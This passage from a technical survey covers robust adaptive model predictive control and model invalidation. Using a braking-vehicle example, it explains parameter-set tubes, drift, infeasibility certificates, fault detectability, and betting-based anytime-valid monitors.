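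Exact membership sets are nested automatically, but approximations may not be. Köhler and colleagues enclose the surviving parameters in a cube, and several cubes of the same size can enclose the same long, thin set. Some of these extend outside the previous cube, so the algorithm moves the new cube to fit inside the previous one.

Reusing the old plan is difficult when the tube follows a trajectory predicted with the centre of the parameter set. An update moves the centre, so the same inputs produce a different trajectory and tube. Köhler and colleagues prove that, when the parameter set is a cube, the new tube still lies inside the old one, because the centre moves by at most half the reduction in the cube's width. The proof does not cover a parameter box whose sides shrink at different rates, although such a box would often fit the data more closely.

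*Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (Sasfi, Zeilinger and Köhler, 2022) removes this restriction by letting the optimiser choose the parameter value used for the central trajectory. The optimiser can keep the old value, so the old plan is still available whatever the shape of the new set.

The terminal premise limits how much initial uncertainty a scheme can handle. If θ could be as low as 0.5, a disturbance of −0.05 would cancel full braking, and no distance would be enough for a moving vehicle to stop. Lu and colleagues recompute the terminal conditions at every step, so their terminal set can grow as the parameter set shrinks, whereas one computed in advance stays as small as the initial uncertainty requires.

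### When the parameters drift

The main theorems for all three schemes assume constant parameters. Suppose the data have narrowed θ to between 7.3 and 7.5, and brake fade then lowers it to 6.8 during a period of light braking, which provides almost no information about θ. The controller still calculates a worst-case stopping distance of 29.4 m from 20 m/s, but the actual worst case is now 31.7 m.

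Forgetting old data brings the true value back into the set, but it can break recursive feasibility. With θ between 7.1 and 7.7, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s may safely be 31 m from the obstacle. If the observations behind this range expire and the set returns to [6, 9], the required distance rises to 36.4 m, and no admissible plan remains because the controller can no longer guarantee that the vehicle can stop, even though the physical danger is the same.

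Köhler and colleagues describe a fix for parameters that change by a bounded amount per step. The controller enlarges the set of parameters consistent with each old observation in proportion to the observation's age, and it also lets the parameter set grow in its predictions. The nesting premise then only requires the next set to lie inside the set that the old plan predicted for that time. Since the old plan already allowed for the growth, the controller can still reuse it.

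Allowing for drift reduces precision. Suppose θ can change by at most 0.01 m/s² per step. An observation under full braking initially limits θ to ±0.5, but after ten seconds it limits θ only to ±1.5, which is as wide as the original range. If the brakes stay constant and disturbances are spread evenly, the expected width of the set under continuous full braking levels off at about 0.24. Without the allowance for drift, it would fall to 0.07 within one stop.

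Planning for future drift has a smaller effect in this example. A vehicle with θ at least 7.1 now needs 30.8 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 30.3 m, because the brakes may weaken further while it is stopping.

The designers also need to know the maximum rate at which θ can change. A road that ices over can reduce θ from 7.4 to 2 within one step, and a bound large enough to allow this would make every earlier observation useless.

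### Computation and caution

A more exact tube leaves more room for the controller but takes more computation. Köhler and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated mass on a spring with uncertain stiffness and damping, with the controllers planning 14 steps ahead. One was a 2019 scheme by Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer, which optimises many auxiliary variables to describe how the uncertainty spreads. Another, published by Lu and Cannon the same year, uses a flexible tube in which each face of the polytope moves separately.

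| Method | Optimisation variables | Inequality constraints | Tube size at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer | 18,173 | 18,228 | 0.75 |
| Lu and Cannon's flexible tube | 266 | 1,092 | 0.83 |
| Köhler and colleagues | 30 | 1,092 | 0.87 |
| Their simplified formula | 30 | 336 | 2.48 |
| Predictive control with one exact model | 14 | 84 | none |

The 30-variable method gives a tube only 16 per cent larger than the most exact one. Simplifying further isn't worthwhile here because it nearly triples the tube. Updating the parameter set added about 2 per cent to the computing time, so most of that time goes to planning for a set of models rather than updating the set.

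The number of variables can be a poor guide to computing time, however. When Lu and colleagues timed their 2020 scheme against that of Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer on a system with two states and three unknown parameters, the totals were 0.31 and 0.32 seconds. The polytope in this test had 9 faces, compared with 18 in the spring example, and the 2020 scheme has auxiliary variables that the 2019 flexible tube avoids. Both schemes used the same update rule, so both shrank the parameter set to 18.26 per cent of its original volume in 100 steps.

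Nonlinear systems need a different way to measure the tube. Sasfi and colleagues use a control contraction metric, a measure of distance that varies with the state. The designers choose it together with a feedback law so that, without disturbances or parameter errors, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at a guaranteed rate. The tube contains all states within a distance δ of the central trajectory. A differential equation for δ replaces the recursion for r. Contraction reduces δ, while parameter errors and disturbances increase it.

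They tested the method on a simulated drone flying in a vertical plane among obstacles, in wind. The drone's inverse mass was known to within 1 per cent. At first the controller could find a safe plan only through the wider of two gaps. After 0.15 seconds, one update cut the parameter set by 42 per cent, and the controller then found a safe plan through the narrower gap. A standard linear design would have needed a safety margin of more than 100 m by the end of the planning horizon.

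The range of uncertainty is small, though, and Sasfi and colleagues state that the optimiser would have no solution if it were much larger. Computation time is also an obstacle. One solver iteration took 60 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with 55 without adaptation and 4 for a controller with one exact model. Only two iterations fit into the 150-millisecond sampling interval, and nonlinear solvers usually need more. Integrating the tube equation more coarsely cut the time without adaptation to 20 milliseconds, with an error below 5 per cent.

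### Safe inputs and informative inputs

If the set never shrinks, recursive feasibility is unaffected, but the controller stays as cautious as it was at the start. Caution can also keep the set from shrinking, because a vehicle that stays far from the obstacle never has to brake hard and so never collects the braking data that could rule out models. An optimiser that minimises only the predicted cost does not account for the value of information that would improve later plans.

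Lu and colleagues add such a credit by having their controller minimise the usual cost minus γβ, where β is a lower bound on the excitation along the planned trajectory and γ is a weight the designers choose. The exact excitation condition is not convex, so they replace it with a stricter condition linearised around the previous plan. Because the optimiser can choose a low β, the added term never makes the problem infeasible. With γ = 1,000, the parameter set shrank to 16.56 per cent of its original volume in 100 steps, compared with 18.26 per cent without the credit, and total computing time rose by about a tenth.

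In a longer run, the volume fell to 12.75 per cent after 100 steps and 0.25 per cent after 5,000. The controller replans after every input, so the excitation it achieves can differ from what it planned. The stability theorem requires γ to be zero from some point on, although the safety constraints hold throughout.

In *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020) object that forced excitation can continue after the uncertainty has become harmless, and that a smaller parameter set does not always improve control. Their controller predicts how much the next input would shrink the set, assuming that the next measurement matches its best estimate. It then builds a second, narrower tube from the predicted set and minimises the worst-case cost over that tube. The original tube must still satisfy all constraints, so a wrong prediction of how much the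 set will shrink cannot make a plan unsafe.

For the vehicle, with θ between 6 and 9 and a best estimate of 7.5, a brake command u would leave a predicted range of 7.5 ± 0.5/u. Full braking would narrow the range to 7 to 8 and reduce the guaranteed stopping distance from 36.4 to 30.8 m. Half braking would give a range of 6.5 to 8.5 and a distance of 33.3 m, and a command below one third is predicted not to narrow the range at all. If only the stopping distance matters, lowering the upper limit of 9 brings no benefit.

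The predicted set of models depends on the input, and the spread of the tube depends on both the set and the input. The constraints therefore contain products of unknowns, which make the optimisation non-convex. Parsi and colleagues limit the extra computation by predicting the narrower tube for only part of the planning horizon, but this also reduces the incentive to explore.

### Learning an unknown function safely

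In the schemes so far, the form of the equations is known and only some parameters are unknown. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) treat the dynamics as an unknown function. They use Gaussian process regression to estimate the function from data, with an uncertainty band around the estimate. The uncertainty set contains every function that lies within all the bands computed so far. With a chosen probability, it contains the true function at all times, provided that the noise is bounded and the designers know an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures its complexity.

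Their controller is pessimistic about safety, so each plan has to satisfy the constraints and return to a known safe set under every function in the uncertainty set. It is optimistic about learning, so the plan has to reach an informative state under only one of those functions. If the real system follows that function's prediction closely, it reaches the informative state and collects data there. If it deviates, the deviation shows that the function was wrong. The controller learns something in either case, so it doesn't need to know in advance how to reach informative states.

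Prajapat and colleagues prove that this method learns the dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time, with a high probability of remaining safe throughout and without resetting the system to its starting state. A second version stops exploring once its performance is close to the best possible. The tolerance cannot be smaller than a limit proportional to the noise. The guarantee covers only policies that the controller can reach through a continuous series of safe ones, so the controller may never find a good policy if every way of learning about that policy is risky.

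### Safety without persistent excitation

*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full plan with a safety filter. A primary controller proposes an input, and the filter changes it as little as possible while ensuring that a backup controller could still keep the system safe. For the vehicle, the backup controller would be full braking. The filter predicts the trajectory under the backup controller and requires it to stay in the safe set and end in a backup set, which must be invariant under every parameter value in the initial range.

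The prediction uses the current parameter estimate, and an estimator supplies a certified bound on the error of each parameter. The filter uses these bounds to calculate how far the real backup trajectory could deviate from the predicted one, and adds that distance as a margin. If the estimate of θ is 7.5 with an error of at most 1.5, the predicted position after two seconds of full braking can be wrong by up to 3 m. When the bound falls to 0.5, the margin falls to 1 m. The general formula is less favourable, since its margin can grow exponentially with the length of the prediction.

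Daş and colleagues prove that the system stays safe under these conditions without persistent excitation. If the inputs are uninformative, the error bounds stop shrinking and the filter stays conservative, but the bounds remain valid. Tube-based control also stays safe without persistent excitation. Its proof of recursive feasibility does not rely on excitation, which Lu and colleagues need only to prove that the parameter set converges.

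One simulation used a drone that had six unknown parameters and was about 59 per cent heavier than its nominal model. A filter using the nominal model let the drone drop below its minimum height, while the robust adaptive filter kept it within all limits.

The guarantee is incomplete because the filter's optimisation problem may have no solution at some later time, which recursive feasibility rules out in the tube schemes. Daş and colleagues propose switching to the backup controller when this happens, since its safety does not depend on the current estimate, though it does require the true parameters to lie in the initial range. Their model also assumes constant parameters and has no disturbance term, and their example estimator derives its error bounds from equations without noise. Those bounds would not be valid for the braking vehicle, where a disturbance of 0.05 m/s in a full-braking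 step is indistinguishable from an error of 0.5 m/s² in θ.

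## Proving that no allowed model fits the observations

An empty membership set proves that at least one assumption is false. A monitor can prove this without computing the set. It uses an optimisation solver to search for a parameter value in Θ, and a disturbance within the bound for every step, that together reproduce the recorded transitions. If no solution exists, the data invalidate the uncertainty set. This alarm cannot occur while the assumptions hold, because the true parameters and disturbances would then be a solution. Where sensors measure only part of the state, or measure it with errors, *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harirchi and Ozay, 2017) treats the hidden states and the errors as further unknowns.

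### Infeasibility certificates

A solver that reports "no solution" has ruled out infinitely many candidates, and when the constraints are linear, a short calculation can check the result. If the constraints are Av ≤ b, where v lists the unknowns, an infeasibility certificate is a list y of non-negative weights, one per constraint, with yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0. Multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding the results cancels the unknowns and leaves the contradiction that zero is at most a negative number. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such weights exist whenever the constraints have no solution.

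Suppose the vehicle brakes fully on ice and loses 0.20 m/s in one step. Three inequalities are enough for a contradiction:

| Source | Inequality | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Braking strength at least 6 | −θ ≤ −6 | 0.1 |
| Disturbance at least −0.05 | −w ≤ 0.05 | 1 |
| Observed drop of 0.20 | 0.1·θ + w ≤ 0.20 | 1 |

θ and w cancel on the left, and the right-hand sides add up to −0.6 + 0.05 + 0.20 = −0.35. The sum is therefore 0 ≤ −0.35, which is impossible.

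A certificate can also combine transitions that each fit an allowed model on their own. If two steps of full braking remove 0.66 and 0.84 m/s, the first fits any θ between 6.1 and 7.1 and the second any θ between 7.9 and 8.9. Adding the two observations and their disturbance limits gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.08. The limits 6 and 9 on θ have zero weight in this sum, so no constant braking strength, inside or outside Θ, could have produced both drops within the disturbance limits.

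Certificates are short and often require no extra computation. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (2026) uses them to prove that no admissible input can keep a given state inside a given set, and notes that their size grows only polynomially with problem size. *Goldfarb-Idnani Revisited* (2026) examines a standard algorithm for quadratic programs, which many predictive controllers solve at every step. When the algorithm cannot continue because the problem is infeasible, the multipliers it has already computed are the certificate.

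Certificates of infeasibility are worth checking because solvers work with rounded numbers. *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (2026) tests two solvers on 39 infeasible problems and checks their certificates against the original problem data. At an infeasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁷, 36 certificates from one solver and 33 from the other passed. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes a stricter check for neural networks. The solver may round internally, but it must export the weights in its certificate as fractions, which a separate program checks in exact arithmetic. Rounding could not overturn a contradiction of 0.35 m/s, but it might overturn one that rests on a drop barely below the permitted 0.55 m/s.

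### What a certificate refutes

A certificate refutes the model and disturbance bound together, not either one alone. The size of the contradiction shows how far each assumption would have to be relaxed to restore a solution. Lowering the limit on w from −0.05 to −0.40 would be enough, and so would lowering the limit on θ from 6 to 2.5. An error of 0.35 m/s in the measured drop would also be enough, since the example assumes exact speed readings. Assumptions with zero weight play no part in the contradiction, so engineers have fewer to check. After the drops of 0.66 and 0.84 m/s, they would check whether the braking strength is constant before checking its range.

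Monitors that use outer approximations of the membership set keep the guarantee against false alarms but can miss contradictions. *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) declares a fault when the parameters allowed by the newest data do not overlap the previously computed set, and notes that too loose an approximation can hide the fault. In the earlier example with an unknown gradient c, a full-braking drop of 0.78 m/s and a coasting drop of 0.03 m/s left a parallelogram in which θ + c is at most 8.3. A later full-braking drop of 0.92 m/s requires θ + c to be at least 8.7, so the exact set becomes empty. The upright rectangle around the parallelogram contains points where θ + c is as high as 9.3, so a monitor that stores only the rectangle raises no alarm.

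### Switched systems

Many machines, such as a heating system whose pumps switch on and off, change between modes. A switched affine model describes each mode with its own linear equations plus a constant. The active mode may be unknown to the monitor, so the data have to fit at least one mode at every step.

Harirchi and Ozay express this with a 0-or-1 variable for each mode and step, and require exactly one of them to be 1 at each step. For the other modes, a large constant M loosens the equations until they exclude nothing. The result is a mixed-integer linear program. Uncertain coefficients complicate this because they multiply unknown states, so Harirchi and Ozay replace each such product with a new variable whose size is at most the coefficient's uncertainty times the size of the state. The replacement is exact because the model's coefficients can vary freely within their limits from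 step to step. If a coefficient were constant but unknown, products would again link the new variables at different steps. They prove that the program has no solution if and only if the data invalidate the model.

When a model can switch between modes, one list of weights is not enough, because the proof has to exclude every possible mode sequence. Four modes over eight steps allow 65,536 sequences. Solvers exclude them in groups by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards a case once its linear constraints have no solution. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a solver that can write the whole tree of cases to a file for an independent checker, and one version of that checker has been formally verified. The file does not cover presolving, the solver's initial simplification of the problem, so an error there could go unnoticed.

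Such errors occur in mature software. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), proof logging on a set of combinatorial problems exposed nine false optimality results from the commercial solver Gurobi and four wrong results from an exact version of SCIP. An optimality result is similar to an invalidation because it means that no better solution exists. Checking the proofs took a median of almost six times as long as solving the problems, which would be too slow for many control loops, though a vehicle could still record the proof to be checked later.

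### How long a fault can stay hidden

The constraint problem grows with every transition, so a monitor that runs for hours has to drop old data. Dropping data cannot cause a false alarm, but it can remove a transition needed to prove a contradiction. Harirchi and Ozay avoid this loss for faults that have a known model. They call a fault T-detectable if no sequence of T inputs and outputs is possible under both the fault model and the normal model. Once such a fault has lasted for T samples, the latest T samples must contradict the normal model, so a sliding window of length T is enough to detect the fault with a delay of at most T samples. This assumes that the fault is permanent. A fault that nobody has modelled can still raise an alarm, but this limit on the delay does not apply.

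Engineers can compute T before deployment. They put both models into one mixed-integer program, treat the inputs as unknowns and require the outputs to agree. If the program has no solution, the fault is T-detectable. Otherwise, they increase T and try again. The search may never end, because some faults are not T-detectable for any T, and proving that a fault is one of these is very hard for switched systems in general. For two models with one mode and n states each, and no inputs, noise or uncertainty, it is enough to try T = 2n + 1.

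In the braking example, the fault is ice with θ = 2:

| Brake command u | Possible drop on ice (m/s) | Possible drop under the assumed model (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.275 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.55 to 0.95 |

The two ranges are separate when 0.2·u + 0.05 is less than 0.6·u − 0.05, which means u is above 0.25. A single step of braking harder than that always exposes the ice. At a constant command of 0.25 or less, the ice can stay hidden forever, because a steady disturbance of +0.05 on ice produces a drop of 0.2·u + 0.05, and θ = 6 produces the same drop with a disturbance of 0.05 − 0.4·u, which is within the bound. An uphill gradient of 5.1 per cent supplies the +0.05 disturbance, so a vehicle that brakes gently while climbing an icy hill may never record a contradiction. Random disturbances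 would usually expose the ice sooner, but T-detectability covers the worst case.

Harirchi and Ozay remark that a fault which never leads to an abnormal trajectory might not matter much in operation. The example supports this under full braking, where brakes with θ = 5.5 can escape detection only while the vehicle loses at least 0.55 m/s per step, which is all the stopping-distance proof requires. Under gentle braking, however, undetected ice can matter a great deal. It does no harm until the vehicle has to brake hard, and by then the vehicle may be too close to the obstacle to stop in time.

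### Detection in heating and cooling systems

Harirchi and Ozay tested the method on a simulated building with four rooms, heated by water from two pumps through two concrete slabs. The fault was a valve stuck halfway, which halved the heat transfer from one pump but left all temperatures in a plausible range. They calculated that the fault was detectable with T = 8, which is 40 minutes when sampling every five minutes. The search took 37 seconds, compared with almost three hours for an earlier method. In a simulation where the fault began at sample 51, the method raised an alarm at sample 53.

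The choice of sensors mattered more than their number. Without noise or uncertainty, T was 2 both for four thermometers that measured all four rooms and for three that measured two rooms and one slab. With noise and uncertainty, T rose to 7 for the three that included the slab and to more than 100 for the four that measured only rooms.

A different valve fault had no finite T. The valve could close but opened only halfway, so it behaved normally as long as its pump stayed off. Harirchi and Ozay therefore define weak detectability, which considers only trajectories that include an event that can reveal the fault. When they required the pump to be on at the start of the window, T was again 8. Ice is also weakly detectable, with T = 1, if the brake command in the window exceeds 0.25.

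Harirchi, Yong and Ozay (2017), in *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models*, simplified the mixed-integer program and added a measure of how close two models are to being distinguishable. Their distinguishability index is the smallest difference in noise that would make the two models produce the same trajectory, divided by an upper limit on that difference. For ice at a fixed brake command, the smallest difference is 0.4·u and the limit is 0.1, so the index is 4u. At u = 0.1 it equals 0.4 however long the window is. Harirchi and colleagues treat such a plateau as a practical sign that no finite T exists, and use its height to calculate how much the noise would have to be reduced for one to exist. Here the disturbance bound would have to fall below 0.4 times its present value, or less than 0.02 m/s.

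Another example is an air-conditioning system sampled every ten minutes. T was 4 for a fan at half speed, 8 for a chiller pump at half speed, and 16 for a biased humidity sensor. The guaranteed delays therefore range from 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, which may be acceptable in a building but would be too long to be useful in a car.

If the normal inputs reveal too little, the controller can choose more informative ones. The software library *ZETA* (2025) designs a sequence of inputs for which the possible outputs of several rival linear models no longer overlap. For the vehicle, any command above 0.25 separates ice from the assumed brakes. The library needs a list of models, but *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) allows a fault to be any set of system matrices within a known range. A continuous range usually includes faults too small to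 expose with certainty. One step of full braking always exposes a braking strength below 5, but may miss one between 5 and 6.

### Models known only from data and a smoothness bound

The tests so far need equations for the normal system. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* replaces them with earlier measurements and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the unknown function can change. Each measurement therefore bounds the function's value at every other point, more loosely at greater distances. The tightest bounds at each point form an upper and a lower envelope. If a new trajectory cannot fit between the envelopes under any allowed noise, the model is invalidated. Fitting proves little, because many functions besides the true one lie between the envelopes. Using only some of the earlier data saves time but widens the envelopes,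 which can cause missed contradictions but not false alarms.

The smoothness bound itself may be wrong. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, test it on pairs of observations. They start from a nominal model, such as a simulator, and assume a bound on how fast the model error changes. Let rᵢ be the residual at the state and input zᵢ, and σ the largest possible observation error. For a single component of the state, the assumptions are contradictory if some pair satisfies

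|rᵢ − rⱼ| > Σ Lₗ·|zᵢₗ − zⱼₗ| + 2σ

where the sum runs over the components l of the state and input. The noise counts twice because both residuals may be wrong by σ. As with the certificates, a violation shows only that L and σ cannot both be right.

Suppose that in the vehicle's nominal model, speed drops by 0.75·u, and the designers assume that the model's error depends only on u and changes by at most 0.15 m/s as u goes from 0 to 1. These assumptions cover every θ from 6 to 9. If coasting gives a residual of 0 and full braking on ice gives −0.55, the difference of 0.55 exceeds 0.15 + 2·0.05 = 0.25, so the observations refute the assumptions.

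Now suppose that ice doesn't affect gentle braking but caps the drop in speed at 0.20 m/s per step, which is closer to how real tyres behave. All data with u up to 0.25 then agree with the nominal model, and the test passes. Because the residual is 0 at u = 0.25, the smoothness bound implies that, before disturbances, full braking removes at least 0.59 m/s per step, when it actually removes 0.20.

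### The trilemma

Huang and colleagues prove that no cleverer method can avoid this problem. They consider a program that receives a nominal model, a finite number of observed transitions and a fixed sequence of inputs. Before the inputs are applied, the program has to return a tube that contains the system's trajectory, or decline. If the sequence passes through a region without data, no deterministic program can have all of these properties:

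- The tube is sound, so it contains the trajectory of every system that fits the data.
- The tube has finite width.
- The model error is unrestricted away from the data.

The proof constructs two systems that agree at every observed point. In a small region around one planned state and input, where there are no data, the next state is higher by *a* in one system and lower by *a* in the other. The program receives the same data from both systems, so it returns the same tube. After this step their states are 2*a* apart, so a sound tube must have a half-width of at least *a*. Because *a* can be arbitrarily large, no finite width is enough.

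Bounding the error and requiring it to be smooth makes a finite tube possible, but by the two-system argument the tube still has a minimum width. This minimum depends on how far the later dynamics drive the two trajectories apart and on the size of the gap in the data, since a smooth error can grow less in a small gap.

Huang and colleagues' own method, ForeReach, gives up the third property. It takes L as an input, which the designers must justify independently, for example from equations with known parameter ranges. With valid bounds, every completed tube in their tests of a simulated point mass and a vehicle contained the true trajectory. The method certified 69.5 per cent of the safe plans that a learned controller proposed when 400 observations were spread over a fixed grid, and 97.1 per cent when the same number were placed along the regions those plans visited.

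In another experiment, the declared Lipschitz constant was deliberately too small. The actual constant over the tested region was 31.7 times larger, but the pairwise test passed because the model error was flat at every sampled point and rose only at higher speeds. Without noise, the method certified a plan that hit an obstacle. With bounded noise, the test passed again, but the noise widened the tube so much that the method declined at step 7. Even with the declared constant halved, the test rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

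Estimating the constant from the same data would not have helped, since three slope estimators all returned zero. Finite data can refute a smoothness bound but cannot verify it, because one can always add a steep bump between the data points without changing any observation.

### Unfalsified disturbance bounds

Data can likewise falsify a disturbance bound but not validate it. In *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025) take the term "unfalsified" from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that surviving tests does not validate a theory. They propose two ways of choosing an unfalsified disturbance bound from data.

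The optimistic bound, which Li and colleagues start from, is the smallest under which some model fits the data. The pessimistic bound is large enough to cover every sequence of disturbances consistent with the data. Suppose θ is known to be 7.5, which predicts a drop of 0.75 m/s over one step of full braking, and each speed reading can be wrong by 0.02 m/s. If the readings before and after the step differ by 0.81 m/s, the true drop is between 0.77 and 0.85, so the disturbance was between 0.02 and 0.10. The optimistic bound is therefore 0.02 and the pessimistic bound is 0.10. The designers' bound of 0.05 lies between them, so the data neither refute nor establish it.

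New data can raise the optimistic bound but never lower it, and the data rule out any smaller bound. The pessimistic bound can rise or fall, and it may not exist if the sensors reveal too little about the disturbances. Hühnerbein and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in a simulation that used a linear model to explain data from a nonlinear pendulum on a cart.

A monitor that always adopts the latest optimistic bound can never invalidate its model, because it enlarges the bound whenever the data would otherwise contradict the model. After the full-braking step on ice, with exact speed readings and θ between 6 and 9, the bound would rise from 0.05 to 0.40 m/s. The model would fit the data again, but full braking would guarantee a drop of only 0.20 m/s per step, and the guaranteed stopping distance from 20 m/s would grow from 36.4 to 100 m.

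## Accumulating evidence against a model with a bounded false-alarm rate

An infeasibility certificate requires a hard limit on the disturbance. If disturbances are random and unbounded, every observation is possible under the model, and a monitor can at most show that the data are improbable. Suppose that w in the braking example is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05 m/s. Full braking on ice removes about 0.20 m/s per step, which is eight standard deviations below the average for the weakest allowed brakes (θ = 6), so a single step is convincing evidence against the model. Brakes with θ = 5.5 are harder to detect because they remove about 0.55 m/s per step, and brakes with θ = 6 remove that little in about one step out of six. The monitor then has to combine weak evidence from many steps, and it needs a rule for when that evidence is enough to reject the model.

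### Why repeated tests raise too many false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a correct model, provided that the analyst runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. A monitor checks the data after every transition. If it tests each transition separately at this level, a false alarm is more likely than not within 14 steps, or 1.4 seconds. Testing all the data so far at each step makes false alarms build up more slowly, but with a fixed threshold one still occurs eventually. Splitting the 5 per cent among the tests keeps the overall false-alarm probability within 5 per cent, but Kurečka and colleagues note that this requires increasingly conservative thresholds.

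A monitor is anytime-valid at level α if the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α. The monitor can then check after every step and stop at any time.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

The standard way to achieve this is to imagine a bettor who gambles against the model. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each transition, the bettor stakes all of it and names a payoff e(x) ≥ 0 for every possible next state x. The bet is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution p in the uncertainty set:

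Σ p(x)·e(x) ≤ 1

After the transition, the wealth W is multiplied by the payoff for the state that occurred. While the model is correct, the expected wealth after the next step is at most the current wealth, whatever happened before. A non-negative score that starts at 1 and has this property is called a test supermartingale.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score rarely becomes large:

P(W reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α

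To see why, suppose the bettor stops when the wealth reaches 1/α or after T steps, whichever comes first. Fair bets cannot raise the expected wealth above 1, whatever rule the bettor uses to stop. The wealth is at least 1/α in runs that end in an alarm and at least zero in all others, so the expected wealth is at least the probability of an alarm times 1/α. That product is therefore at most 1, and the probability is at most α. This holds for every T and hence for an unlimited run. The alarm rule is therefore to stop when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent.

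The proof does not require independent observations or unchanging dynamics, and each bet may depend on the past in any way. It also works for e-processes, a broader class of scores that includes all test supermartingales. The expected value of an e-process is at most 1 no matter when the monitor stops.

For the vehicle under full braking, one fair bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the drop in speed is below 0.60 m/s, which has a probability of at most one half when θ is at least 6, and by 0.5 otherwise. This bet raises an alarm after eight steps on ice and after about 13 when θ = 5.5. Another fair bet multiplies the wealth by 370 if the drop is below 0.45 m/s, which has a probability of at most 0.135 per cent under the model, and by 0.5 otherwise. It raises an alarm after one step on ice, but when θ = 5.5 it usually halves the wealth at each step and will probably never raise an alarm.

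The bettor can divide the initial wealth equally between the two bets and let each half grow or shrink separately. The total is still a test supermartingale. It reaches 20 after one step on ice, and after about 16 steps with θ = 5.5.

Under a hard disturbance bound, brakes with θ = 5.5 could go undetected forever if the disturbance were steady. The statistical monitor detects them because it assumes that disturbances average zero, given the past. That assumption can also fail, for example on a constant 5.1 per cent downhill gradient, where brakes with θ = 6 look exactly like brakes with θ = 5.5 on a level road and the monitor raises the alarm just as soon.

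### How fast the wealth grows

Kurečka and colleagues use a small example, the windy line world, to compare bets. At each step, an agent on a row of cells chooses to move left or right. In the model, the agent moves in the chosen direction with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise slips one cell the other way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so a move right succeeds with probability 0.95 and a move left with probability 0.55.

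Suppose the agent always chooses right, and the monitor's bet pays 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip. The highest expected payoff under the model is 0.85·1.1 + 0.15·0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. Because the payoffs multiply, the relevant measure of growth is the average logarithm of the payoff under the true probabilities:

0.95·log 1.1 + 0.05·log 0.4 ≈ 0.045

An alarm at wealth 20 requires a log-wealth of log 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 67 steps.

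A high expected payoff is not enough. A bet that pays 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip is also fair and has a true expected payoff of about 1.12, but the first slip permanently reduces the wealth to zero.

### Completeness for polytopic models

Some hypotheses cannot be tested by betting, because no test supermartingale grows when they are false, although a more general e-process does. Kurečka and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with polytopic robust models, which have finitely many states and actions and, after every history, an uncertainty set that is a convex polytope of distributions over the next state. For any monitor with a false-alarm probability of at most α, there is a betting monitor with the same guarantee that raises its alarm no later on any history possible under the model.

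The proof uses the fact that the environment may choose a different distribution from the uncertainty set after every history, so a process that switches from one allowed behaviour to another is also allowed. The theorem does not apply to a model in which θ is unknown but constant, because that model rules out a switch from θ = 6 to θ = 9. The theorem also gives no method for choosing the bets, and a valid monitor with badly chosen bets may never detect anything.

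### Two ways to build a fair bet

Both methods that Kurečka and colleagues study start with a positive weight for each possible next state and turn the weights into a fair bet. Turning the weights into a fair bet is enough to guarantee the bound on the false-alarm rate, so the weights can come from any source, even a neural network.

The scale construction divides all weights by the largest expected weight under any allowed distribution. The other method, reverse information projection, treats the weights as a distribution q and finds the allowed distribution p\* closest to q in Kullback–Leibler divergence. It then assigns each outcome x the value q(x)/p\*(x).

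Suppose the monitor correctly estimates that moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95, and uses 0.95 and 0.05 as weights. Projection gives p\* = (0.85, 0.15) and payoffs of 1.118 and 0.333. Wealth then grows as fast as any fair bet allows here, reaching 20 after about 59 steps. Scaling gives payoffs of 1.166 and 0.061, so one slip reduces wealth by 94 per cent, and the alarm takes about 500 steps. Scaling can also produce the same bet as projection, but only from different weights.

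If the guess lies inside the uncertainty set, projection pays 1 for every outcome, so the wealth doesn't change. This is the best bet wherever the model is right, because any other fair bet loses log-wealth there on average. Scaling gives this neutral bet only when all the weights are equal. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, for any fair bet on a polytopic model, some choice of q makes projection pay at least as much for every outcome.

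### Learning which bets to place

The true probabilities are unknown, so the monitor has to learn useful weights while it runs. Kurečka and colleagues describe each possible next state by a few features, such as its coordinates or the probability the model assigns to it. The state's weight is the exponential of a linear combination of these features. Before it starts, their monitor draws 300 sets of coefficients at random and gives each an equal share of the initial wealth. Sets that predict well soon hold most of the total wealth, and the monitor raises the alarm when that total reaches 1/α.

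They call this a mixture of linear monitors. For an exact mixture over a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that after T steps

log W_mix ≥ log W_k − |k|²/(2σ²) − d·log(1 + 2BTσ) − d/2

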